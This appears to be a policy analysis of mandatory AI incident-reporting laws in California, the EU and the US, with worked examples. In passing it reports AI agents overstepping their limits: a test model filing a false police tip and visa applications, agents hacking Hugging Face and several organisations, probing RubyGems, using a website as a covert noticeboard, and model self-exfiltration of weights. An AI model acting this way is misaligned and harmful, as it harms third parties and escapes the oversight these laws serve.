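# Mandatory serious-incident reporting for AI developers: what the laws capture and what they miss

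## What an incident reporting duty consists of

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation on a company to tell a public authority, within a set time, about a defined kind of event. Such duties are long established in industries where mistakes can kill people. American hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and makers of medical devices report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. Duties covering artificial intelligence are newer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only two jurisdictions that, as of July 2025, had a mandate covering general-purpose AI, the kind of system behind chatbots. They were China, whose 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content to the government, and the European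 Union, whose AI Act of 2024 covers "serious incidents". California followed in September 2025 with SB 53. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use California's term, "critical safety incident", and define it identically.

The argument for mandatory reporting is that developers know far more about their models than governments do and have the least reason to share bad news. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that a voluntary system puts candid companies at a disadvantage, because disclosing details draws more scrutiny than keeping quiet.

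### The seven parts

Any incident reporting duty, whether for aircraft or chatbots, has to specify who must report, which events count, what starts the reporting period, how long it lasts, who receives the report, who may read it, and the penalty for not reporting.

Deciding who must report is harder for AI than for airlines, because one company trains a model, others build products on it, and any of them or a user may be the one that knows about a failure. SB 53 places the duty on developers, based on the computing power they use. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train one is a "frontier developer" and must report critical safety incidents. Frontier developers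 whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million have heavier obligations, such as publishing a safety framework.

Neither computing power nor revenue measures danger. Computing power is a proxy for capability that a developer can calculate before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider this advantage when it reviews the definitions each year, along with how simple they are to apply and whether outsiders can check them. Revenue is a way to identify the companies that can afford the paperwork. The legislature said it aimed to follow the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but it conceded in the same list of findings that those smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

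A reporting duty also sets a deadline. SB 53 counts it from discovery, so the time before discovery is not included. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing, which sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police, who heard about it in early October, complained of a delay of roughly two months. If the event had counted under SB 53, the law's usual fifteen-day limit would have started only in late September, and Anthropic would probably have met it.

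Reporting deadlines vary with urgency. The EU's data protection regulation allows 72 hours, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes, and California shortens its fifteen-day deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Short deadlines make reports less accurate because the engineers who could write a good report are still working out what happened. The usual remedy is to require a brief notice first and the findings later.

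Who receives a report affects what people will put in it. In American aviation, staff can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. NASA also runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of some 800 companies joined, so the choice of recipient alone does not explain the aviation system's success. People may also be less frank depending on who else can read the report. A frank account records what failed and when the company knew, which Hoefer points out could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, although state officials may pass them to the legislature,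 the governor or the federal government.

Under SB 53, a developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to a Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

### Which events count: hazard, near miss, harm

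Most of the argument over these laws concerns the remaining part, the reporting threshold, which sets the conditions an event must meet before the duty applies. Small changes in its wording can have large effects. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their data-breach laws, so companies did not disclose breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

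Safety researchers sort trouble by how far it has gone. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident with actual harm is what most people mean by an accident. (Usage wobbles, and Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents as well.)

For example, suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to delete old entries from a test database of made-up patients. By mistake, the agent's password also opens the live database. Suppose also that the EU AI Act covers this agent. The Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to a result such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

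| What happens | Kind of event | Serious incident under the EU definition? |
|---|---|---|
| The password opens both databases; the agent has not started | Hazard | No |
| The agent deletes the whole test database | Near miss | No |
| The agent deletes the live database; staff restore it from a backup within two hours and no patient suffers | Incident with limited harm | Probably not, since the disruption is reversible |
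| The agent deletes the live database; the backup fails, a doctor prescribes a drug that the lost record warned against, and the patient dies | Incident with serious harm | Yes, since the definition includes indirect causes |

The agent makes the same mistake for the same reason in every deletion. Whether the event crosses the reporting threshold depends on the state of the backup and one patient's luck, neither of which has anything to do with the model. If only the death is reported, the authority learns of the fault too late to prevent it, even though an engineer would have learned nearly as much from the deletion of the test database.

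Harmless events are also far more common than harmful ones. One hospital study that Wei and Heim cite found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Both figures come from medicine, and nobody has established the ratio for AI. If it is similar, a duty to report only serious harm leaves out nearly all incidents and near misses.

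Current definitions differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that the definitions of the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, require harm to have occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm" events. California's definition mostly requires harm, but it includes one category, a model deceiving its developer, that requires no injury.

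American federal guidance of October 2026 defines incidents by control of the agent rather than by harm. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with two security agencies, uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. The deletion of the test database, a near miss when judged by harm to patients, could therefore be a full control incident if wiping the whole database went beyond the agent's task. A "control near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. In what follows, "near miss" means an event that could have caused the harm a law is concerned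 with but did not.

### Other documents that resemble an incident report

A company sends an incident report to an authority because something went wrong. Public disclosure has a different audience, and NIST lists it separately from notifying the government and from coordinating with affected parties. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website, and also published an account of this and other episodes.

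Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. The report describes what the company expected of the model, which may be very different from what the model later does. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

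In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company's controls work. Six technology companies promised external audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. A whistleblower's report comes from an employee and needs no decision by the company, so it is the natural check on a company that stays silent. SB 53 protects such employees and also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident through the same state office that receives the companies' reports.

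### Warning and record

An incident report can alert an authority in time to act, for example by warning other hospitals that run the same agent. It can also add to a record used later to work out how often systems fail. SB 53's findings mention both uses, saying that prompt reports let the government respond to emerging risks and that reporting systems make it possible to monitor what AI does after release.

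These purposes call for different designs. A warning has to come fast, even if it is half wrong, and warnings have to be rare enough that someone reads them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues for keeping lower-risk events in voluntary channels, partly because broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early signals. A record can wait for the facts, but it has to include harmless events and use a uniform format. It also needs a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which the events occurred, because forty deleted databases would be a scandal in a thousand hours of agent work but might be a good safety record in a billion.

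Existing thresholds seem to serve neither purpose well. Arnold and Llerena object that if only mass casualties or enormous damage can trigger a report, officials will already know what it contains. Hoefer focuses on the record that reports would build over time. He argues that it could show which failures of control recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. Such a record would require many reports of minor incidents.

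Punishment complicates both purposes. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries and concluded that reporting systems rarely pursue learning and accountability together, because a company that expects a fine has reason to keep quiet. But accountability can also bring benefits. Kesari's study also found that compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, perhaps because it deterred careless practice. The following sections assess each law as a warning system and as a record.

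### US federal law, September to December 2026

There is no general federal duty to report AI incidents. According to a Reuters explainer on CNA dated 16 September 2026, AI developers face no broad requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, so a company may not have to report alarming behaviour it sees in testing.

Older rules apply to some AI incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, so the duty depends on the company's own judgement. This rule fits AI awkwardly. NIST distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source. A company whose agent breaks into someone else's network may have suffered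 no breach of its own. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the SEC specify which AI failures are material, for instance errors that force a company to compensate or assist many customers.

Data-breach laws apply only when personal information is exposed. All 50 states require companies to notify the people affected, and federal statutes add duties in sectors such as healthcare and finance, but there is no comprehensive federal rule. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, and the Justice Department can prosecute fraud and computer crime, but these powers apply after the fact and do not require anyone to report incidents.

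In October the White House tried to fill the gap with an announcement from its new Super Intelligence Force, which said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The announcement contained few of the seven parts. It named the developers and, loosely, the events, but it gave no way of monitoring compliance and no sanction, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed Axios. The Force assigned an official to design the reporting process only days later. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. NIST and its partners issued guidance on 16 October, but it is voluntary. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said the next day that it was considering mandatory reporting, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls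 New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027 if that period began when it was created on 4 October.

Two bills before Congress would create a real duty. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Department of Commerce. The department would choose which models to cover based on their capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would require incident reports and outside review, and would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting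 it to expand incident reporting and to override only state laws that are less strict. Neither bill had become law at the start of December 2026.

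## The EU rule for high-risk AI systems

The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and emergency triage. Annex I lists products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and an AI system can be high-risk because it is one of these products or a safety component in one. When a high-risk system leads to serious harm, Article 73 requires the company behind it to tell a regulator. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody has to report under it before December 2027 because the EU has postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

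### Who reports, and to whom

The duty to report falls on the provider, the company or public body that puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, even if someone else developed it. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred, even if the provider is based elsewhere. National authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident, even if they have taken no action.

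*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and gives the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, sole charge of certain systems. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports to the AI Office instead of to a national authority. The AI Office forwards the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. AI in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure mostly stays with the national authorities.

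An organisation that uses a system, such as a hospital, is a deployer. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty itself. This probably explains why the time limits in Article 73 run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The wording does not settle whether a deployer's knowledge also starts the provider's time limit. On a strict reading it does, even if the hospital tells nobody for a week. The more natural reading is that the hospital's knowledge counts only when the hospital is the one reporting, since a provider can hardly meet a deadline it does not know has started.

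### The four kinds of harm

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results. Article 3(49) of the Act lists them under these letters:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
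- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this. "Irreversible" is a demanding condition. A two-day power cut can be very serious, but it may not count under (b) if engineers fully restore the grid.

Category (c) has the opposite problem. It is the only category without the word "serious", so read literally it could cover a single job applicant whom a recruitment system rejected because of her sex. In its guide, the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence reads the category much more narrowly, counting only infringements that interfere significantly, and on a large scale, with rights under the EU's Charter. Its examples are a recruitment system that discriminates by ethnicity or gender across many applicants, and a credit-scoring system that turns down everyone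 from particular neighbourhoods. Some limit of this kind seems necessary if authorities are to read the reports. But a provider could then treat each early complaint as too small to report until enough had accumulated to show a pattern.

### How close the link must be

The words "directly or indirectly" matter most for systems that advise people, because a human decision comes between the system's output and the harm. Without "indirectly", a provider could always argue that the doctor or the loan officer made the final choice. Standard Intelligence counts a wrong medical analysis that harms a patient through a physician's later decision as an indirect serious incident, because the output contributed to the harm.

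A provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The Act attaches no number to "reasonable likelihood", and for many AI systems it will be hard to judge. For example, a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate gets some of them wrong even when it works as its maker intended. If one of those patients dies, the provider has to judge whether the error was an incident at all, and whether the staff would have done anything differently without the tool.

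Article 73 requires a provider to investigate only after it has reported an incident, so a provider that never looks into a death may never find the link to its system that would oblige it to report. The Act addresses this gap through a separate duty of post-market monitoring, which requires providers to follow a written plan for tracking how a system performs in use. How well this works will depend on the plans, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on them.

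### The time limits

The provider must always report immediately once the relevant condition is met. The numbers of days are maximums, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident.

| Event | Condition for reporting immediately | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | A causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |
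| Death | A causal link, or the suspicion of one | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | Awareness of the infringement | 2 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several member states. Within the fifteen-day limit, a provider must consider severity when deciding how soon to report, so it should report a patient's paralysis sooner than damage to a warehouse.

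The EU rule sets a shorter reporting deadline for a ruined power station than for a death, probably because an infrastructure failure can go on hurting people while officials wait, whereas linking a death to software may need a medical inquiry. The rule has no equivalent of California's 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers, because it does not count a danger that has not yet hurt anyone as a serious incident.

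The rule is less clear about when the reporting deadline starts than about how long it is. The deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of "the serious incident", and an event counts as one only if an AI system led to the harm. A provider could therefore know about a death for weeks and argue that it did not yet know about a serious incident. A strict regulator would reply that a provider who knows of the death and of the system's part in the patient's care has enough to suspect a link.

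To make the short deadlines workable, the Act allows an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, so an authority that wants the full explanation will have to press for it, using the provider's duty to cooperate.

### After the report

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission. Software makers normally patch faults as soon as they find them, which can destroy evidence.

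The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include ordering a withdrawal or recall. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them. On paper, this is a fairly fast warning system once a provider reports an incident.

The penalty for not reporting depends on which regulator supervises the provider. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can fine the providers it supervises for breaking any applicable provision of the Act. It can also impose daily payments, capped at 5% of average daily income or turnover, on a provider that resists an investigation or ignores the Office's decisions. For other providers, each member state sets its own penalties within the terms of the Act.

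### The Commission's draft guidance and template

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on these reporting rules by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, eight weeks late, together with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November. In its notice announcing the draft, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission promised clearer definitions, practical examples and an explanation of how Article 73 fits with other reporting laws. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the draft also covers how to assess causation and when a provider becomes aware of an incident, the two points on which the Act is least clear.

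The reporting template has five sections, which begin with administrative information, data on the system and details of the incident, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* says the template is meant to standardise reporting and harmonise the information that providers send to the authorities. This would also make the reports more useful as a record. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the draft guidance's main purposes as early warning, accountability, timely correction and transparency, and does not include measuring how often systems fail.

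No final version of the guidelines seems to have appeared. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected one to apply from 2 August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still listed the document as a draft that month. The Omnibus set new dates for several other guidelines but not for this one. The delay does little harm while no provider has to report, but companies designing their reporting procedures now have only a draft to work from.

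### When the duty takes effect

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. Under the new timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it kept its original date of 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not change its text.

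Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, sets the rule that makes a system high-risk. Until it applies, no system has that status, so the reporting duty in Article 73 covers no systems. Latvijas Banka says that the reporting duty itself applies from December 2027 and August 2028. That is correct in practice, though legally the delay comes through Article 6.

Article 111(2) of the Act seems to prevent a regulator from using the definition in Article 6, which is already enacted, to enforce Article 73 today. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption does not cover the Act's bans on certain practices or some large EU databases.

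The exemption also outlasts the postponement. It depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so a company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without having to report serious incidents. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies that update their products heavily will lose the exemption sooner, but the Act leaves room for argument over which updates are significant. The exemption seems a larger gap than the delay, because some of the oldest and most widely used systems could remain exempt the longest.

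### Medical devices and other sectors

The Act limits reporting for industries that already have to report accidents under other EU laws, so that they do not report the same event twice. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, its provider reports only breaches of fundamental-rights law (category (c)) under Article 73, and reports deaths and injuries under the medical-device rules. The same limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent EU reporting duties, though the Act does not list which duties are equivalent.

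Article 73 does not apply at all to products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, for which the Act leaves most obligations to the laws of each sector. The Omnibus moved machinery into Section B. The Commission must write requirements reflecting Article 73 into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028, so factory robots should eventually have a similar reporting rule. For the other Section B products, the corresponding commitment covers the Act's design requirements, such as risk management and accuracy, but not Article 73.

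These arrangements spare companies duplicate paperwork, but they split incident reports across several laws. Counting the deaths connected with AI in Europe would require combining reports under Article 73 with reports under the device rules and several transport laws, each with its own definitions.

### A patient ranked too low

Suppose a German company starts selling a triage system in 2029, after all the new dates have passed. The system ranks emergency department patients by urgency, from one to five. Assume for now that it is not a medical device.

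On 3 March a woman with chest pain arrives at a Belgian hospital. The triage system puts her at level four, the doctor follows the ranking and sees other patients first, and the woman dies three hours later. Nobody suspects the software yet, and no report is due. On 6 March the hospital's review finds that the ranking made no sense, but the hospital does not tell the provider until 8 March. The provider's engineers check the logs on 9 March and find that the system discarded the patient's blood pressure because a new monitor had sent it in an unfamiliar unit.

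The event still counts as a serious incident despite the doctor's decision, because the definition covers incidents that lead to harm indirectly. The provider now suspects a causal link with a death and must report to the Belgian authority immediately. The latest date for the report is 18 March if the ten days run from when the provider heard, or 16 March if they run from the hospital's discovery. A report on 9 March would meet either deadline.

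The provider files an incomplete first report. Using the sections of the Commission's draft template, it could contain roughly the following:

- Administrative information: the names of the provider and the hospital, a contact person, and a note that a complete report will follow.
- System data: the product, the software version, its intended use, and the other countries where hospitals use it.
- Incident details: a patient died on 3 March after the system ranked her at level four and a doctor followed the ranking; the system had ignored her blood pressure; the provider suspects that this delayed her treatment.

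The provider must then find out which other hospitals use the same monitors and correct the fault. It must inform the authority before installing a patch that could make the original error impossible to reproduce, and would be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version. The Belgian authority notifies the Commission at once and has until 16 March to take appropriate measures. The report is useful here because any hospital with the new monitors faces the same danger.

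Small changes to the facts can alter or remove the duty to report. If the woman survives with permanent heart damage, the deadline becomes fifteen days, and the provider needs a reasonable likelihood of a link between the system and the harm, not just a suspicion. If the doctor would have ranked her at level four without the system, there may be no link. If a nurse notices her pallor and moves her to the front, Article 73 requires no report, even though the system has the same fault.

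The system may well be a medical device too, since it judges medical urgency. If so, the provider reports the death under the device rules and does not have to report it under Article 73. The provider would still have to report under Article 73 if, for example, the system regularly ranked women below men with the same symptoms, since that could breach EU law against discrimination.

### What falls outside

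Systems that are not high-risk are the largest group outside the rule. A general chatbot usually has only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to go to bed and he dies, Article 73 does not apply, though the advice may be as bad as the triage system's ranking. The most capable models behind such chatbots have a separate reporting duty under Article 55, which the Commission's draft guidance does not cover.

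Providers also have some influence over whether their systems are classified as high-risk. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk. The provider makes that assessment itself and must document its reasons, which the authorities can ask to see. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count unless its failure would endanger people or property. A provider that interprets these exceptions broadly can avoid the reporting duty along with the other duties for high-risk systems.

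Another gap is that Article 73 covers systems "placed on the Union market", and a hospital that builds a triage system for its own use does not place it on a market. This may be loose drafting, since a later paragraph of the article also mentions systems "put into service", which suggests that the drafters meant to include systems built for in-house use.

The rule does not cover near misses because its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. OlarteMoure's summary describes a serious incident as one in which a system "causes or may cause" death or other harm, but the Act's definition does not include "may cause". In the triage example, the fault could have misranked hundreds of patients before one died, and misrankings that caused no harm would not have been reportable.

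Harms that nobody connects with an AI system also go unreported, and they are harder to address because no change to the threshold would capture them. If the hospital had recorded the woman's death as an ordinary heart attack, neither it nor the provider would have had anything to report. The link is easiest to miss when a system shifts many decisions slightly, for instance by making every patient in one group wait ten minutes longer. No single doctor would notice this pattern, and finding it would require analyzing thousands of cases.

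## The EU rule for the most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Unlike Article 73, it already covers products on the market. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

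### Whom Article 55 binds

The duty applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure, and the Commission can designate other models. Under the rules collected in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. Models released for anyone to download are not exempt. Companies that only build products on such a model have no duty under Article 55, although they may be the first to hear of any harm.

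Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. Unlike Article 73, Article 55 sets no deadline in days and no test of causation.

Article 55 also does not define a serious incident. It relies on the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49), which the drafters wrote for AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) replaces "system" with "model". That is probably the only workable reading, but a model does nothing until someone builds it into a system. If an app maker instructs a sound model never to recommend a doctor and a user dies, the model's provider has to judge whether the model directly or indirectly led to the death.

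### The deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted this voluntary document, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter deals with serious incidents and sets these deadlines for a first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
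| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The two-, ten- and fifteen-day limits match those in Article 73, which has no five-day limit. The Code also specifies that harm to health can be mental, so a user's severe psychological crisis after months of talking to a chatbot could count even without physical injury.

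Each deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. This is clearer than the wording of Article 73, but here too a company that never looks for a link may never have to report. The Code therefore requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for customers, users and other outsiders to report incidents to the company or the authorities.

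The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase the Code doesn't define. A signatory may also cover several similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period. This saves time when the aim is a quick warning, but it makes incidents harder to count, since one report could cover a single incident or fifty.

### Breaches that injure nobody

The five-day category is the main difference from a rule limited to injuries, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. These include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Code defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of the weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor.

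Theft of model weights is worth treating as an incident in itself, because a thief can run the model with its safeguards removed, and any harm may come much later, in a form that nobody traces back to the theft.

The wording is less clear than the table suggests. The deadline applies when the involvement of the company's model "led to" the breach, which describes an AI agent breaking into a network better than it describes a person stealing the model's weights. The definition of exfiltration mentions unauthorised actors, so the drafters evidently meant to cover such theft too. The Code also does not define "serious" for breaches.

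A bigdifficulty is that the Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definition of any term defined in Article 3. "Serious incident" is one of those terms, and its four kinds of harm do not include a cybersecurity breach. A company could argue that a breach causing none of those harms is not a serious incident and need not be reported. The counterargument is that this reading would leave the five-day category with almost no purpose, and that signatories knew what they were accepting. A company that has not signed the Code can more easily argue that it need not report such a breach.

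### What a report must contain

The first report must give the following, as far as the company knows it:

- the start and end dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's part in the incident
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The company can provide two further items later. One is an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed. The other is any pattern from the company's monitoring that seems connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. The Code therefore brings some near misses into reports, but only as background to a serious incident. Near misses that never lead to one do not require a report, however many there are.

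While an incident is unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. The Code considers an incident resolved when the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. The company is the first to judge when that has happened, but the deadline is still firmer than Article 73, which sets none for a complete report.

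Suppose a signatory discovers on 4 June 2027 that an outsider has copied the weights of its newest released model. It must report the theft by 9 June. If it files that day and is still investigating, it must send updates by 7 July and 4 August. If it finishes fixing the security flaw and assessing what the thief could do with the model on 20 August, its final report is due by 19 October. The thief may still have the weights by then, because the Code requires signatories to repair the harm only where possible.

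The Commission published a standard reporting template in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether that will hold in practice. The company does its own root-cause analysis. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

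### Signatories and non-signatories

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident commitment. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Signing the Code changes only how a company proves that it complies with the Act. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code until a harmonised European standard exists, and the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate for that purpose. A company that has not signed must still report serious incidents without undue delay and show by other adequate means that it does so. If it took three weeks to report a death, the Commission would surely point to the Code's ten-day deadline, but it would have to prove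 a breach of Article 55, because the Code's deadlines are not law.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. For models already on the market when the rules began in August 2025, enforcement does not start until August 2027, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

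The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office required more than 30 companies to explain missing summaries of their training data, a matter unrelated to incidents. The Office separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself.

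### The reports made public so far

OpenAI told the Commission about its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face before these powers began. On 23 July, a Commission spokesman confirmed that it had received a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, also briefed the Commission. Officials said both companies told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

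On 7 September the spokesman confirmed another incident report from OpenAI, after outside researchers had revealed that its agents had used a German programmers' website as a noticeboard. He declined to say when the report had arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident without undue delay.

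Researchers said OpenAI's agents had also targeted the software registry RubyGems and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI filed no formal report on this episode and said it could not confirm the attempt. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* suggests that the company may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The article also counts the German website among the unreported incidents, which conflicts with the spokesman's statement eleven days earlier. His statement is on the record and seems the better evidence.

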